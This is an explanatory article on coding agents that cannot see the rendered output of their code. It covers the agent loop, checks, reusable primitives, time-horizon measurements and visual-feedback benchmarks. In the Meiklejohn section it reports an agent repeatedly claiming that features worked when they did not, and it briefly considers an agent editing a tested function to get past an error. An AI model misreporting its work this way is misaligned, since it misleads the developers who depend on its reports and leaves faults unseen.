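# Coding agents that cannot see their output: primitives, checks and unattended loops

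## What a coding agent does and what it can observe

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on the programmer's files until it writes a closing message instead of another command. Earlier coding assistants returned code for a person to paste in and try, but a coding agent tries the code itself, which is why people can leave it to work for hours.

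That arrangement suits software whose results are text. But a lot of software produces something else, such as a page on a screen, a game, a sound or the movement of a motor. An agent can run such a program without receiving anything a user would see or hear.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to add a legend showing which colour belongs to which line in a web page's line chart. The legend must fit on the page without covering the data, at both phone width (390 pixels) and desktop width (1280 pixels). A person could judge the result in seconds by opening the page and narrowing the window.

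### One turn of the loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest, supplying the model's tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. A tool is a function the model can ask the harness to run, such as opening a file or running a command in a terminal. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives an example in which the opening instructions show the model how to write a request for the weather in a city. The model writes the request with "San Francisco" filled in. The harness finds the request in the reply, runs the function and adds the answer, "61°, Partly cloudy", to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and Willison considers those that execute code the most powerful. A basic version of this loop takes a few dozen lines of code.

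For the chart, the loop might go like this. The harness sends the model the request, its standing instructions and the list of tools. The model requests the file that draws the chart, and the harness returns the source text. That text contains the names and colours of the lines, so the model can write an edit that puts a legend in the top right corner. The harness saves the edit. The model then requests the build, the command that assembles the site from its source files. The harness returns a few lines of text and an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends (zero, by convention, for success). If the edit had broken the programming language's grammar, the text would probably have given the file and line, and the model could have made a repair on the next turn. Here the build succeeds, so the model has no error to fix and writes a closing message saying that the legend is in place.

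On a phone the legend may cover half the lines. The build would have returned exactly the same text.

Willison explains that the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation each time. That conversation must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can take into account at once. Providers measure the window in tokens, the numbered pieces that software splits text into before the model processes it. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, every message, every file the agent reads and the output of every command take up space in the window. One debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens, and the model makes more mistakes as the window fills. Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when the window is nearly full.

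The context window therefore determines fairly exactly what an agent can observe. The model works from what is in the window and what it learned in training. If no tool has put the legend's position into the window, the model cannot use that position in its next step.

In an ordinary session, a person can tell the agent about some of what it cannot see. For example, the programmer opens the page, notices that the legend covers the chart's lines and types a complaint, which enters the agent's context window like any other text. In an unattended run, no person reads or corrects the intermediate steps, so the agent doesn't get this feedback. By default, Claude Code also asks permission before it writes a file or runs a command that might change the system, so the user has to settle those permissions before leaving it unattended.

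A run can be unattended even while its owner is at the computer. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers at the company using coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Someone with several sessions open is unlikely to read every step of each.

### What comes back and what does not

By default, an agent receives source text, compiler messages, exit codes, test output and logs. For some jobs, this is all it needs. Willison, in *58 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. After each attempt, a script ran the tests and reported benchmark scores. About 120 automated experiments produced 93 saved changes and a 53% improvement on the benchmarks, while 974 existing tests checked for breakage. The agent could read the full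 outcome of every experiment because it consisted of benchmark scores and test results.

Other kinds of work split into a part that arrives as text and a part that does not:

| The agent is working on | What its commands return | What it misses unless someone arranges otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Source text, build messages, exit codes, server logs | The rendered page: overlaps, cut-off words, unreadable colours |
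| A game | Compiler errors, crash reports, test output | The game in motion: a jump that falls short, a flickering shadow |
| Audio software | Warnings, the length and format of the sound file | The sound: distortion, a wrong note |
| A program for a device | Compiler messages, confirmation that the upload finished | The device's behaviour: a motor that stalls, a light that stays off |

The last column depends on the set-up. A game can print its main character's position sixty times a second, and a sensor can report whether a motor is turning, but somebody has to add the logging or the sensor first.

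An agent may have no picture of a page for one of two reasons, and it matters which. Some models accept only text, so a screenshot is no use to them and facts about the page have to arrive as words or numbers. Many models now also accept images, which the software turns into tokens that the model processes in the same way as text, according to Willison. The usual problem today is that the model could process a picture of the page, but the harness doesn't supply one.

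This fault is much easier to fix. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes a project that needed screenshots of websites. Willison installed shot-scraper, his own command-line screenshot tool, and put one sample command in AGENTS.md, a file of project notes for the agent. That example was enough for the agent to work out how to capture other pages.

The sample command, however, set the image width at 800 pixels. An agent that copied it for the chart would get an image of a layout somewhere between the phone and desktop versions, and the legend could look fine there but fail at 390 pixels. The command also saves the image to disk, and the model can't see it until a tool loads it into the conversation as an image. Anyone judging a finished run should therefore check which images entered the context window and at what widths, because even a model with vision may not have seen the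 relevant layout.

### Checks and primitives

A check is anything the agent can run that returns a readable sign of success or failure. Examples in Anthropic's guide include a test suite, a build and a browser screenshot compared against a design. The guide's reason for having one is that "Claude stops when the work looks done." Without a check, the agent can only go by whether the work looks finished, and a person has to notice every mistake.

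For the chart, a check could be a short script that opens the page in a browser 390 pixels wide and reads the legend's position, which the browser has already calculated. Suppose the script prints that the legend's right edge is at 412 pixels, 22 pixels past the edge of the page, and ends with a failing exit code. The agent now has a result as definite as a compiler error, and it can move the legend and run the script again. Because the output is text, the script also works for a model that cannot accept images.

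A check covers only what it measures. This one would pass even if the legend covered the data, and it doesn't test the desktop layout. The build, which is also a check, passed.

A primitive is a small building block with a stated interface and behaviour, which the agent combines with others instead of writing its own version. For example, a function for placing a legend might take the page width, the rectangle the data occupies and the legend's size. It returns a position on the page that is clear of the data, or an error if none exists. Someone writes and tests the function once, and the agent then calls it instead of inventing coordinates for a layout it has not seen.

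The job needs both the function, which prevents one kind of mistake, and the script, which catches a mistake after the agent has made it. An agent could call a correct placement function with the wrong rectangle, such as one it measured at desktop width, and the legend would overlap the data again.

### How long an agent can work

The best-known measure of long work is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

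A time horizon is easy to mistake for the length of time an agent can run, and it is something else. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, which one can write as

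p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

So 27 hours is how long the job would take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. The agent succeeds at jobs of that length about half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but a harness can keep an agent running far longer by restarting it repeatedly.

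An agent that succeeds half the time across a set of tasks may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR cites an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and varied on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't give the chance of success on a particular job, and rerunning the same agent on a job it always fails would waste money.

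The figures are also rough. A January note for METR (2026), by one of the measure's main authors, cites an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth therefore looks solid, but the figure of 27 is best read as roughly a few working days.

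Estimates from work inside a company are less encouraging. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimated how often coding agents finish the company's research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A 27-hour horizon would suggest much better than even odds on tasks that short.

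The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of task. METR designs its standard tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score. Everyday work depends on prior conversations and familiarity with the code, and often nobody has written down what counts as success. OpenAI's rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgment, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks the models had to design new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

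The gap is even wider for visual work. The January note reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, in which a model operates programs through the screen, and lists poor perception as one cause. Dividing 27 hours by that ratio gives about 16 to 40 minutes. This is only illustrative, since the ratio comes from older models and from using a screen rather than writing code for one. But the chart legend might take a competent web developer half an hour, so an agent with a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes could fail at a job that would be trivial with a 27-hour horizon.

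## Why code gets worse when the agent cannot see the result

Suppose the chart's legend does cover half the lines on a phone, and the agent keeps working. It adds labels just below the legend that pop up when a reader taps a line. It writes a function that saves the chart as an image for a newsletter, reusing the legend's coordinates. It also writes tests, which pass because they take the expected position from its own code. The labels, the function and the tests now all depend on the wrong position, and nobody has caught the error because the only person who could have noticed it is asleep.

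The agent would have repaired a compiler error before it wrote anything that depended on the faulty line. A mistake that shows only on the screen stays in the code and gets harder to fix. Early in the run, moving the legend would have taken a change to a line or two. After the run, somebody has to move the legend, the pop-up labels and the saved image, and rewrite the tests, which fail once the legend is in the right place.

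Mistakes like this are common in games. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole games, lists several that appear only when the game is on screen: a badly framed camera, unreadable menus, a broken level layout, and an action with no visible response.

Mistakes can also do harm just by staying in the context window. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by having models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context, an effect called self-conditioning. Asking a model to check its own work didn't fully eliminate the effect. Cutting the history down to the latest turns helped a lot, but that only suits jobs where the older turns no longer matter. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), both larger and smaller models showed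 the effect, but it disappeared in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Many coding agents now run on models that reason in this way, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them. Anthropic still advises users to clear the conversation after two failed corrections and start again with a better prompt, because failed attempts clutter the context window. Clearing the conversation leaves the files unchanged, though, so the misplaced legend will still be in the code when the next session starts.

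### How small errors add up

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. A check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent repairs every error the check catches. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance that the finished work contains no error is

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nothing checks its work, it has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing a twenty-step task without an error. A check that catches 90% of errors cuts the failure rate per step from 5% to 0.5%, which raises that chance to about 90%.

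The other remedy is to leave the agent fewer things to decide. If primitives settle fifteen of the twenty choices correctly, the agent has a 77% chance of getting the remaining five right without a check. Using both remedies raises that chance to 98%.

The formula also shows why adding more text-based tests may do little to fix bad visual results. Suppose ten of the twenty steps affect only what appears on the screen, and a build and text-based tests catch none of the errors in those steps but 90% of the errors in the other ten. The chance of flawless work is then 57%. Perfect text-based tests would raise it only to 60%, because that is the chance that all ten visual steps succeed.

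The 95% in this illustration is an assumption rather than a measurement, and real steps aren't independent. Self-conditioning makes one error more likely after another, which lowers the chance of a clean result. When errors share a cause, more runs come out clean than the formula predicts, but the bad runs are worse. For example, an agent that has mixed up left and right may get ten things wrong in one run and none in the next.

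The calculation generously assumes that every repair works. If a third of repairs fail, the check eliminates 60% of errors rather than 90%, and the chance of completing twenty steps correctly drops from 90% to 67%. That still leaves out repairs that break something else, which happen often enough that developers regularly complain about them.

### What developers found when they opened the program

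The blogger liminalwarmth, in *Week 4 Roguelike Vibecoding*, describes a Saturday of such complaints. The blogger was making a roguelike, a kind of dungeon-exploring game, by vibe coding, which means prompting an agent for all the code instead of writing any. Claude drew the interface with Pygame, a Python library for games, but couldn't see what it drew.

The title screen had a square picture in the middle of a wider screen. liminalwarmth wanted the agent to mirror a strip of the picture at each side and cover it with a gradient, from fully transparent at the picture's edge to solid black at the screen's edge. The agent repeated the request back correctly and reported that it had carried it out. But each time liminalwarmth loaded the game, the mirrored strips were missing, the gradients ran backwards, or a whole edge of the screen had the wrong opacity. After almost an hour, liminalwarmth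 adjusted the opacity and gradient length by hand.

On the left of the screen, the black has to deepen towards the left, and on the right it has to deepen towards the right. A program that applied one formula to both sides would get one of them backwards but still run without errors. Earlier in the project, the agent had made a similar mistake with the map, flipping the tiles for corridors and corners. liminalwarmth had the impression that it struggled with what "northwest" or "upper left" meant on the game's canvas.

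Repairs also introduced new faults. liminalwarmth spent hours on status-bar highlights with triangular ends because each time the agent got something right, it broke something small elsewhere. The next attempt was a mode inside the game for moving interface elements by hand. It worked at first, but the elements were all drawn in different ways and the same cycle of fixes and new faults began, so liminalwarmth deleted the whole attempt. A separate map editor went much better. The model produced the first version from a single prompt, and a person could use it to place things and see them in position. liminalwarmth concluded that it was better to ask for a tool that makes the interface easy to build than to ask for the interface itself.

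That agent had no pictures, but the one in *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) took screenshots and looked at them, and the results were still bad. Meiklejohn was building Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with Claude. In May, after two weeks of this, the agent would declare each feature done, Meiklejohn would open the app and click around until something didn't work, and the agent would fix only that one thing. Then Meiklejohn would find the next problem.

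The worst case was a redesign of the app's festival pages. The backend compiled, 543 end-to-end tests (which drive the running program as a user would) passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. Meiklejohn accepted the change, but on the live site the large banner at the top was a solid black rectangle, because a formatting mistake had produced an invalid colour code. Tapping the cards on the index page did nothing, because the agent had reused a component that silently discarded their tap instructions. The layout had two stacked boxes where the design had one. It took five more sets of changes, including one that undid the redesign, to deliver what the first should have.

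The dead cards may have looked exactly right, and no still image could have shown that they did nothing. Meiklejohn next planned to require evidence that someone had used a feature, rather than evidence that it had rendered.

Meiklejohn had also written 52 new guardrails in fourteen days, each in response to a particular incident. One blocked the agent from uploading code unless the browser tests had run since the latest change. Another rejected fixed colour codes, which broke the app's dark mode. Each guardrail worked on the mistake it was written for, and then the agent made a different one. Meiklejohn's log of notable failures includes cases where the agent claimed that something worked and the user found that it didn't. These made up 11 of the 22 entries in the first week and 16 of the 34 in the second.

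The log doesn't count the features that worked, so it can't give a failure rate, and the rise from 22 to 34 could simply reflect more work. The share of false claims is more informative. It stayed near half as guardrails were added, and the entries cover four model configurations. Some of the false claims may come from the agent judging its own work leniently rather than from being unable to see the result, and leniency needs a different fix.

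In August, Willison found an obvious fault in a game about raccoons robbing a museum, which Codex had built using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex had reviewed screenshots as it worked, but in the finished game each raccoon had a giant eyeball floating over its head. The agent fixed the fault after Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them and then typed "Fix it".

The game was otherwise good, and it took a single prompt and 52 minutes. Willison (2026) later called October 2026 an inflection point for vibe-coded games, so liminalwarmth's post, from the time of GPT-5, is weak evidence of how often current agents get a gradient backwards. The raccoons show that a fairly recent agent can still look at a picture and miss what a person would see at once.

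Agents also vary in how often they look at their output. On *GameCraft-Bench*, Kimi K2.6 inspected the rendered screen about 21 times per game and Opus 4.7 about 14 times, but GPT-5.5 only about twice. *GameAtlas* (2026) tested 17 agents on game-development work, and they received a median of 17.5 images before first submitting anything. How often they received images depended heavily on the task. When arranging a scene, agents received images in 47 rounds of tool use per task. When flattening the surface of a 3D model so that an image can wrap around it, they received images in only about six, though the two jobs took a similar number of rounds overall. An agent with access to images may therefore do part of its work without them.

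### VF-Coder and the value of seeing the program

Developers' reports can't show how much of the trouble comes from the agent not seeing its output, because nobody did the same job both with and without pictures. *Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on desktop applications.

The benchmark InteractGUI Bench has 984 tasks based on real programs from Flathub, an app store for Linux. The model receives written instructions and screenshots of the real program, and has to write a program that looks and behaves the same, using PySide6, a Python toolkit for windows, buttons and menus. A script then clicks buttons, types text and picks from menus in the new program. It checks that the expected elements are present, their colours are close enough and the layout resembles the original. An app has about nine of these steps on average and counts as solved only if it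 passes all of them.

All the models receive the design as images, but they differ in whether they also see what their own code produces. Liu and colleagues' system, VF-Coder, splits debugging among three agents. A planner assigns the work. An operator launches the program, clicks through it while looking at screenshots, and stops to report a fault when it finds one. A fixer receives a description and screenshot of the fault and edits the code. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the same model inside two general coding agents, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, which debugged from text. They also ran VF-Coder with some or all of its visual feedback removed.

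| Set-up (all with Gemini 3 Flash) | Apps solved | Apps that failed to start | Visual similarity (0 to 1) | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 21.68% | 25.20% | 0.43 | $0.01 |
| Gemini CLI | 24.81% | 7.14% | 0.52 | $0.13 |
| Cursor CLI | 25.46% | 1.59% | 0.50 | $0.17 |
| VF-Coder, text only | 24.79% | 3.25% | 0.52 | $0.14 |
| VF-Coder, operator sees the program, fixer gets text | 27.64% | 5.28% | 0.54 | $0.20 |
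| VF-Coder, both see the program | 28.29% | 4.47% | 0.56 | $0.21 |

With text feedback through Cursor CLI, nearly every program started, compared with three quarters when the model worked alone. But the share of solved apps rose by less than four percentage points, because a program that starts can still have its buttons in the wrong place.

VF-Coder scored 6.6 points higher than the model alone, but seeing the pictures accounted for only 3.5 of those points. The text-only version had already gained 3.1 from having a debugging loop. The effect of the pictures is modest and slightly uncertain. With 984 apps, the standard error of the difference would be about two points if the runs were independent, but it is probably smaller because both versions worked on the same apps.

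Most of those 3.5 points came from letting the operator see the program. Giving the fixer a screenshot as well added only 0.65. So the picture was mainly useful for finding the fault, and once the operator had described the fault, the fixer could usually repair it without a screenshot. In Willison's raccoon example, the agent likewise needed someone to mention the spheres, and then repaired them without further help. The row where only the operator sees the program is a little less trustworthy, because its published colour and click scores match Cursor CLI's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying slip.

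Even the best version left more than 70% of the apps unsolved, so being unable to see the screen was evidently not Gemini 3 Flash's only limitation.

### When the picture doesn't reveal the cause

A picture can make a fault obvious without helping much to fix it. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, studied an agent that wrote code for Blender, a 3D modelling program that Python scripts can control. The agent started with no functions of its own and was meant to build a library of them over repeated cycles, guided by a person who looked only at the rendered scene, not the code.

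The scene was a house with two or three trees and one or two cars around it, built from ready-made models. A coding agent wrote a script, an execution agent ran it and rendered the scene, and the person commented on the picture. Between cycles, a review agent added the functions that had worked to the library. A run succeeded if the scene had all its objects and they stood on the ground, did not overlap, and were plausible sizes.

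Three groups of ten runs differed in how detailed their instructions were. One group had only general goals, another had quantities and size ranges, and the most detailed instructions named the algorithms to use. All thirty runs failed. The agent regularly met three of the four criteria but failed on collisions every time. Its functions for clearing the scene, importing models and setting up lights closely resembled an engineer's own, so it didn't lack programming skill.

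The pictures from the most detailed group show how it got stuck. Its instructions called for a collision test against all the mesh objects in the scene, including the ground, so a tree standing on the ground counted as a collision wherever the script put it. The script tried one position after another until it ran out of time, and the picture showed a house with no trees or cars. When the person commented that objects were missing, the agent rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the collision test. The trees and cars appeared, but some overlapped the house. When the person commented on the overlap, the agent put everything back into the test, including the ground, and the trees disappeared again.

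Each comment was accurate, but several different bugs can produce the same picture. Trees may be missing because the import failed, they are underground, or the script timed out, and a comment about missing trees doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Wang and Wang call this problem a feedback paradox. Comments that take the person little effort don't lead to a working scene, and the ones that would, such as "leave the ground out of the collision test", require the person to read the code, which the arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and Wang expect the problem to be worst where a long chain of causes separates the code from the picture. If a wall is the wrong colour, a comment on the picture is probably enough.

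They added that one instruction about the ground for a fourth group. Three tests, each starting from an empty library, all reached a working scene within three cycles.

They propose exposing some of what happens between the code and the picture. The harness could return a summary of each run, a count of collision retries, a notice that something timed out, or an overlay on the rendered scene that marks which objects the script treated as colliding. With the missing trees, one line reporting that placement had timed out after repeated collisions with the ground might well have ended the cycle. Both a person and the agent could read that line without opening the source code.

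The experiment supports this only indirectly. Because the extra instruction gave the agent the answer, we know that the bug was fixable but not whether a log would have led the agent to the fix. The first three groups also stopped after two cycles, while the fourth had up to three. In the most detailed group, the written instructions themselves had put the ground into the collision test. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they used one evaluator, one kind of scene and only Claude models. Still, liminalwarmth describes a very similar back-and-forth between two faults, and a developer who recognises it can stop commenting on the picture and ask for the program's internal values.

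### A strong model that drew without seeing

Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at producing pictures even when it couldn't see its output.

The AgentDrawBench benchmark has 200 descriptions of pictures, from photographic scenes to diagrams. The agent wrote JavaScript that drew on a canvas. In one condition it saw the canvas after every turn, and in the other it received only the results of running its code. Another model then answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions, with the right text. An unclear answer counted as a failure.

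The agent's pictures passed 85.6% of these checks when it could see the canvas and 83.0% when it could not. Seeing the canvas therefore reduced failures by about 15%, from 17.0% of checks to 14.4%, which helped, but most of the failures remained.

A likely reason is that the code already describes the picture. A program that draws a circle states the circle's position, and a capable model can work out from such numbers which shapes will be next to each other. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this by having GPT-6 Astra redraw 200 images as SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, and then answer questions about them. It answered 69.0% correctly from the SVG code, 65.0% from the picture that the code produced, and 74.0% from the original image. In another test, the agent furnished 30 imaginary rooms and drew them from different directions. Even after the experimenters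 removed its earlier drawings from the conversation, its views placed 99% of the furniture on the same walls as its floor plan. liminalwarmth's agent, which seemed unsure about "upper left", evidently had a weaker grasp of position.

The blind agent also had feedback, because a program can measure things and return the numbers as text. In one of the runs with pictures, the agent measured a headline in two sets of fonts and got widths of 583.8 and 581.2 pixels before drawing it. A blind agent could take the same measurement. In the arithmetic above, this means that some errors that seem to need a picture have a text-based check, such as the script that reads the legend's position from the browser.

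### Why the effect is sometimes small and sometimes large

Letting an agent see its output raises its score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than ten points. *GameDevBench* (2026) turned YouTube and web tutorials into game-development tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 41.1% of the tasks without screenshots or video and 52.0% with them. Liu and colleagues also tested VF-Coder outside their own benchmark, once on copying difficult static web pages and once on repairing complete websites generated by a different tool, Bolt.diy.

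| Source | Model | Job | Score | Without visual feedback | With visual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Copy a static web page | Accuracy of positions | 88.04% | 88.15% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Draw a new picture | Share of checks passed | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Build a desktop app | Apps that pass every step | 24.8% | 28.3% |
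| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Repair a generated website | Accuracy on test cases | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| *GameDevBench* | GPT-5.4 | Develop part of a game | Tasks solved | 41.1% | 52.0% |

The website figure probably overstates how much the pictures help. It compares the sites before and after VF-Coder's repairs, without testing text-only repair, so it includes any improvement that a second round of debugging would have made without pictures.

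The effect in drawing is probably small partly because GPT-6 Astra is a newer and better model, given how well it worked from code alone. The kind of job must matter too, even allowing for the missing control, because Gemini 3 Flash's gains range from about 0.1 points to 10 across three rows of the table. Settling how much the model contributes would require running an older model blind on AgentDrawBench, or GPT-6 Astra with and without pictures on InteractGUI Bench.

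Motion is one thing that makes it harder for an agent to work without seeing its output. *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents videos of 124 animated web pages to reproduce. When Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol could record its own page and compare it with the original, its animation scores rose by 4.0% to 7.0%, while its static appearance scores changed by between −0.3% and 2.5%. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.) Codex had been shrinking the video frames onto contact sheets, and an earlier instruction to inspect each frame at full size as well had helped more, raising every score by 7.3% to 22.0%. When an agent builds the wrong thing, the cause may be that it didn't look closely enough at the design, rather than at its own output.

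Drawing something new also differs from changing something that exists. On a blank canvas, the agent chooses every coordinate, so the information it needs is in code it has just written. On a web page, the browser calculates positions from the window's width, the fonts and the style rules, many of which someone else wrote. Meiklejohn's dead cards came from a component whose behaviour was defined elsewhere in the project. An agent can in principle trace this by reading the code, but it has to know which files to read, and a picture of the result would often be quicker. None of these experiments isolated this factor, though the two largest gains in the table come from game development and from repairing finished websites.

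The scoring accounts for some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues counted individual checks, whereas Liu and colleagues gave credit only to apps that passed every step. If each of GPT-6 Astra's drawings had to pass nine independent checks, roughly the number of steps for an app on InteractGUI Bench, the gain of 2.6 points would become six. At 83.0% per check, 19% of the blind drawings would succeed, and at 85.6%, 25% of the others would. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain on individual checks was also larger for the desktop apps. VF-Coder's programs had the right colours in 76% of cases, against 67% for both text-based agents.

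The checklist also leaves out most of what makes a picture look good. When judges compared canvas drawings by GPT-6 Astra, which could see the canvas, with pictures from the image generator gpt-image-1, they preferred the drawings for lettering 78% of the time, but for anatomy only 15% and for materials 13%. Zhou and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for blind drawings, so seeing may have improved the drawings' appearance without affecting the 83.0%. More chances to look and revise didn't help much. With four times the refinement budget, the agent passed 86.8% of the checks, and the judge preferred the longer run's pictures only 50.5% of the time.

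Someone deciding whether an agent can work without seeing images should therefore consider the task before the model. The chart legend is a bad candidate for blind work because the browser calculates the layout, the page already exists, and one overlap at one width spoils the result. A new diagram with fixed coordinates is a much better candidate, particularly if the agent can measure the text before drawing it.

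## Building the primitives before the agent starts

Before the run begins, a developer can remove the hardest part of the chart job by writing the placement function described earlier and looking at its results on a real page. The agent then has to use that function for the legend and anything else that floats over the chart.

Sometimes the browser already has a suitable primitive. If the legend can have its own row above the chart, ordinary page layout keeps it off the chart's lines at any width, with no need to calculate a position. A placement function is worth writing only if the legend must share space with the chart.

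### A function that places a box

Here is one possible interface, in JavaScript:

```js
// Finds a free corner of a region for a box.
// All sizes are in pixels. x and y are measured from the page's top left corner.
//
// region  { x, y, width, height }     the area the box must stay inside
// box     { width, height }           the size of the box
// avoid   [{ x, y, width, height }]   rectangles the box must not overlap
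// gap     number                      space to leave at the region's edges
//
// Returns { x, y }, the position of the box's top left corner.
// Tries the corners in this order: top right, top left, bottom right, bottom left.
// Throws an error if no corner is free, or if a rectangle in avoid
// reaches outside the region. Never resizes anything.
function placeBox(region, box, avoid, gap)
```

The body would be about twenty lines of comparisons. The interface deserves more thought, because it may be all the agent reads.

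placeBox has one job. It doesn't draw the legend, shorten its text or move the chart, so the agent can call it without worrying about side effects.

placeBox takes everything it depends on as an argument, so the agent can pass in a region 390 or 1280 pixels wide and read the answer in a terminal. The agent still needs the browser to measure the legend, whose size depends on the fonts. A version that read the page width from the browser might be more convenient, but it would depend on what programmers call hidden state. The same call would give different answers in different windows, and the agent would have to open and resize a browser to find out what happens on a phone.

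The comment also documents that the function tries only the corners, so it can fail when there is plenty of room in the middle. The function accepts several smaller rectangles because a single one drawn around all the chart's lines would also include the empty space between them.

The error messages need the most care. Suppose the region on a phone is 390 by 320 pixels, the gap is 8, and the data occupies a rectangle 340 pixels wide and 210 high, starting 40 pixels from the left and 80 from the top. Three calls might go like this:

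| What the agent passes | What it gets back |
|---|---|
| A legend of 140 × 60 pixels | x: 242, y: 8 |
| A legend of 140 × 96 pixels | Error: no free corner for a 140 × 96 box in a 390 × 320 region. Make the box smaller or the region larger. |
| The smaller legend, with the data measured at desktop width | Error: a rectangle to avoid ends at x = 1240, but the region ends at x = 390. Measure both at the same page width. |

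When the taller legend doesn't fit, placeBox throws an error that the agent can read. A less strict function would return a position anyway. The program would still build and run, but the legend would cover the lines, and only a viewer could notice. The last row catches a wrong rectangle passed to a correct function, but only if the rectangle is too big to fit.

Both messages contain the values the function received and a suggested fix. Splunk uses the same idea in a software kit for monitoring agents. If a programmer asks for a connection that nobody has set up, the kit immediately raises an error with instructions for fixing the problem. Returning an empty value instead would cause a cryptic failure somewhere else.

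Finally, the function needs its own test, and the three rows of the table would be good first cases. If an agent later edits placeBox, by accident or to get past an error, the test will fail.

### Why this should lead to fewer mistakes

Building the primitives first leaves the agent with fewer things to decide. If a page has ten floating boxes and two layouts, placing them by hand takes forty coordinates, any of which can be wrong without causing an error. Small risks add up quickly over that many choices, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed. With placeBox, the agent passes in sizes it can measure and doesn't choose any coordinates.

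The function also gives the agent less to read. The comment above takes up very little of the context window. Without the function, the agent would have to find and understand the positioning code in several files before adding another box.

Mistakes also end up in one place. If placeBox has a bug, every box on the page may be wrong in the morning, but one repair fixes all of them. In the earlier example, the pop-up labels and the saved image had copied a bad position, so each copy needed its own repair.

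When an agent cannot see its output, the main advantage of building the primitives first is that a person can check them before the run. That person can look at placeBox on a phone and a desktop screen, and its tests preserve the behaviour they approved. The agent can then rely on the function during an unattended run without a screenshot.

These are arguments, though, and the evidence for them is patchier than one would like.

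### Agrawal's integrations kit

Anish Agrawal tried the approach while building a single package to connect programs to many online services, such as GitHub and Slack, much as the company Zapier does. Prompting a coding agent from scratch produced duplicated code, inconsistent interfaces, long files and bugs.

For the next attempt, Agrawal wrote a detailed DESIGN.md as if the kit were already finished. It included usage examples, pseudocode, and notes on how the kit should feel to build with. Codex reviewed the design and suggested ideas, including a way to switch temporarily to another user's credentials. After a couple of passes, Agrawal had the agent generate the code from this document. The code was better than before but still messy.

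Giving the agent two primitives worked. BaseProvider defines what a connection to a service looks like, and BaseAction defines a single thing one can do with it, such as creating a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agent then only had to fill in these two templates for each service and do some light wiring and testing. According to Agrawal, Codex then matched Zapier's GitHub integrations in under an hour. Agrawal went on to run agents in parallel until the kit covered ten services. By that point, the slowest step was registering for a developer account with each service.

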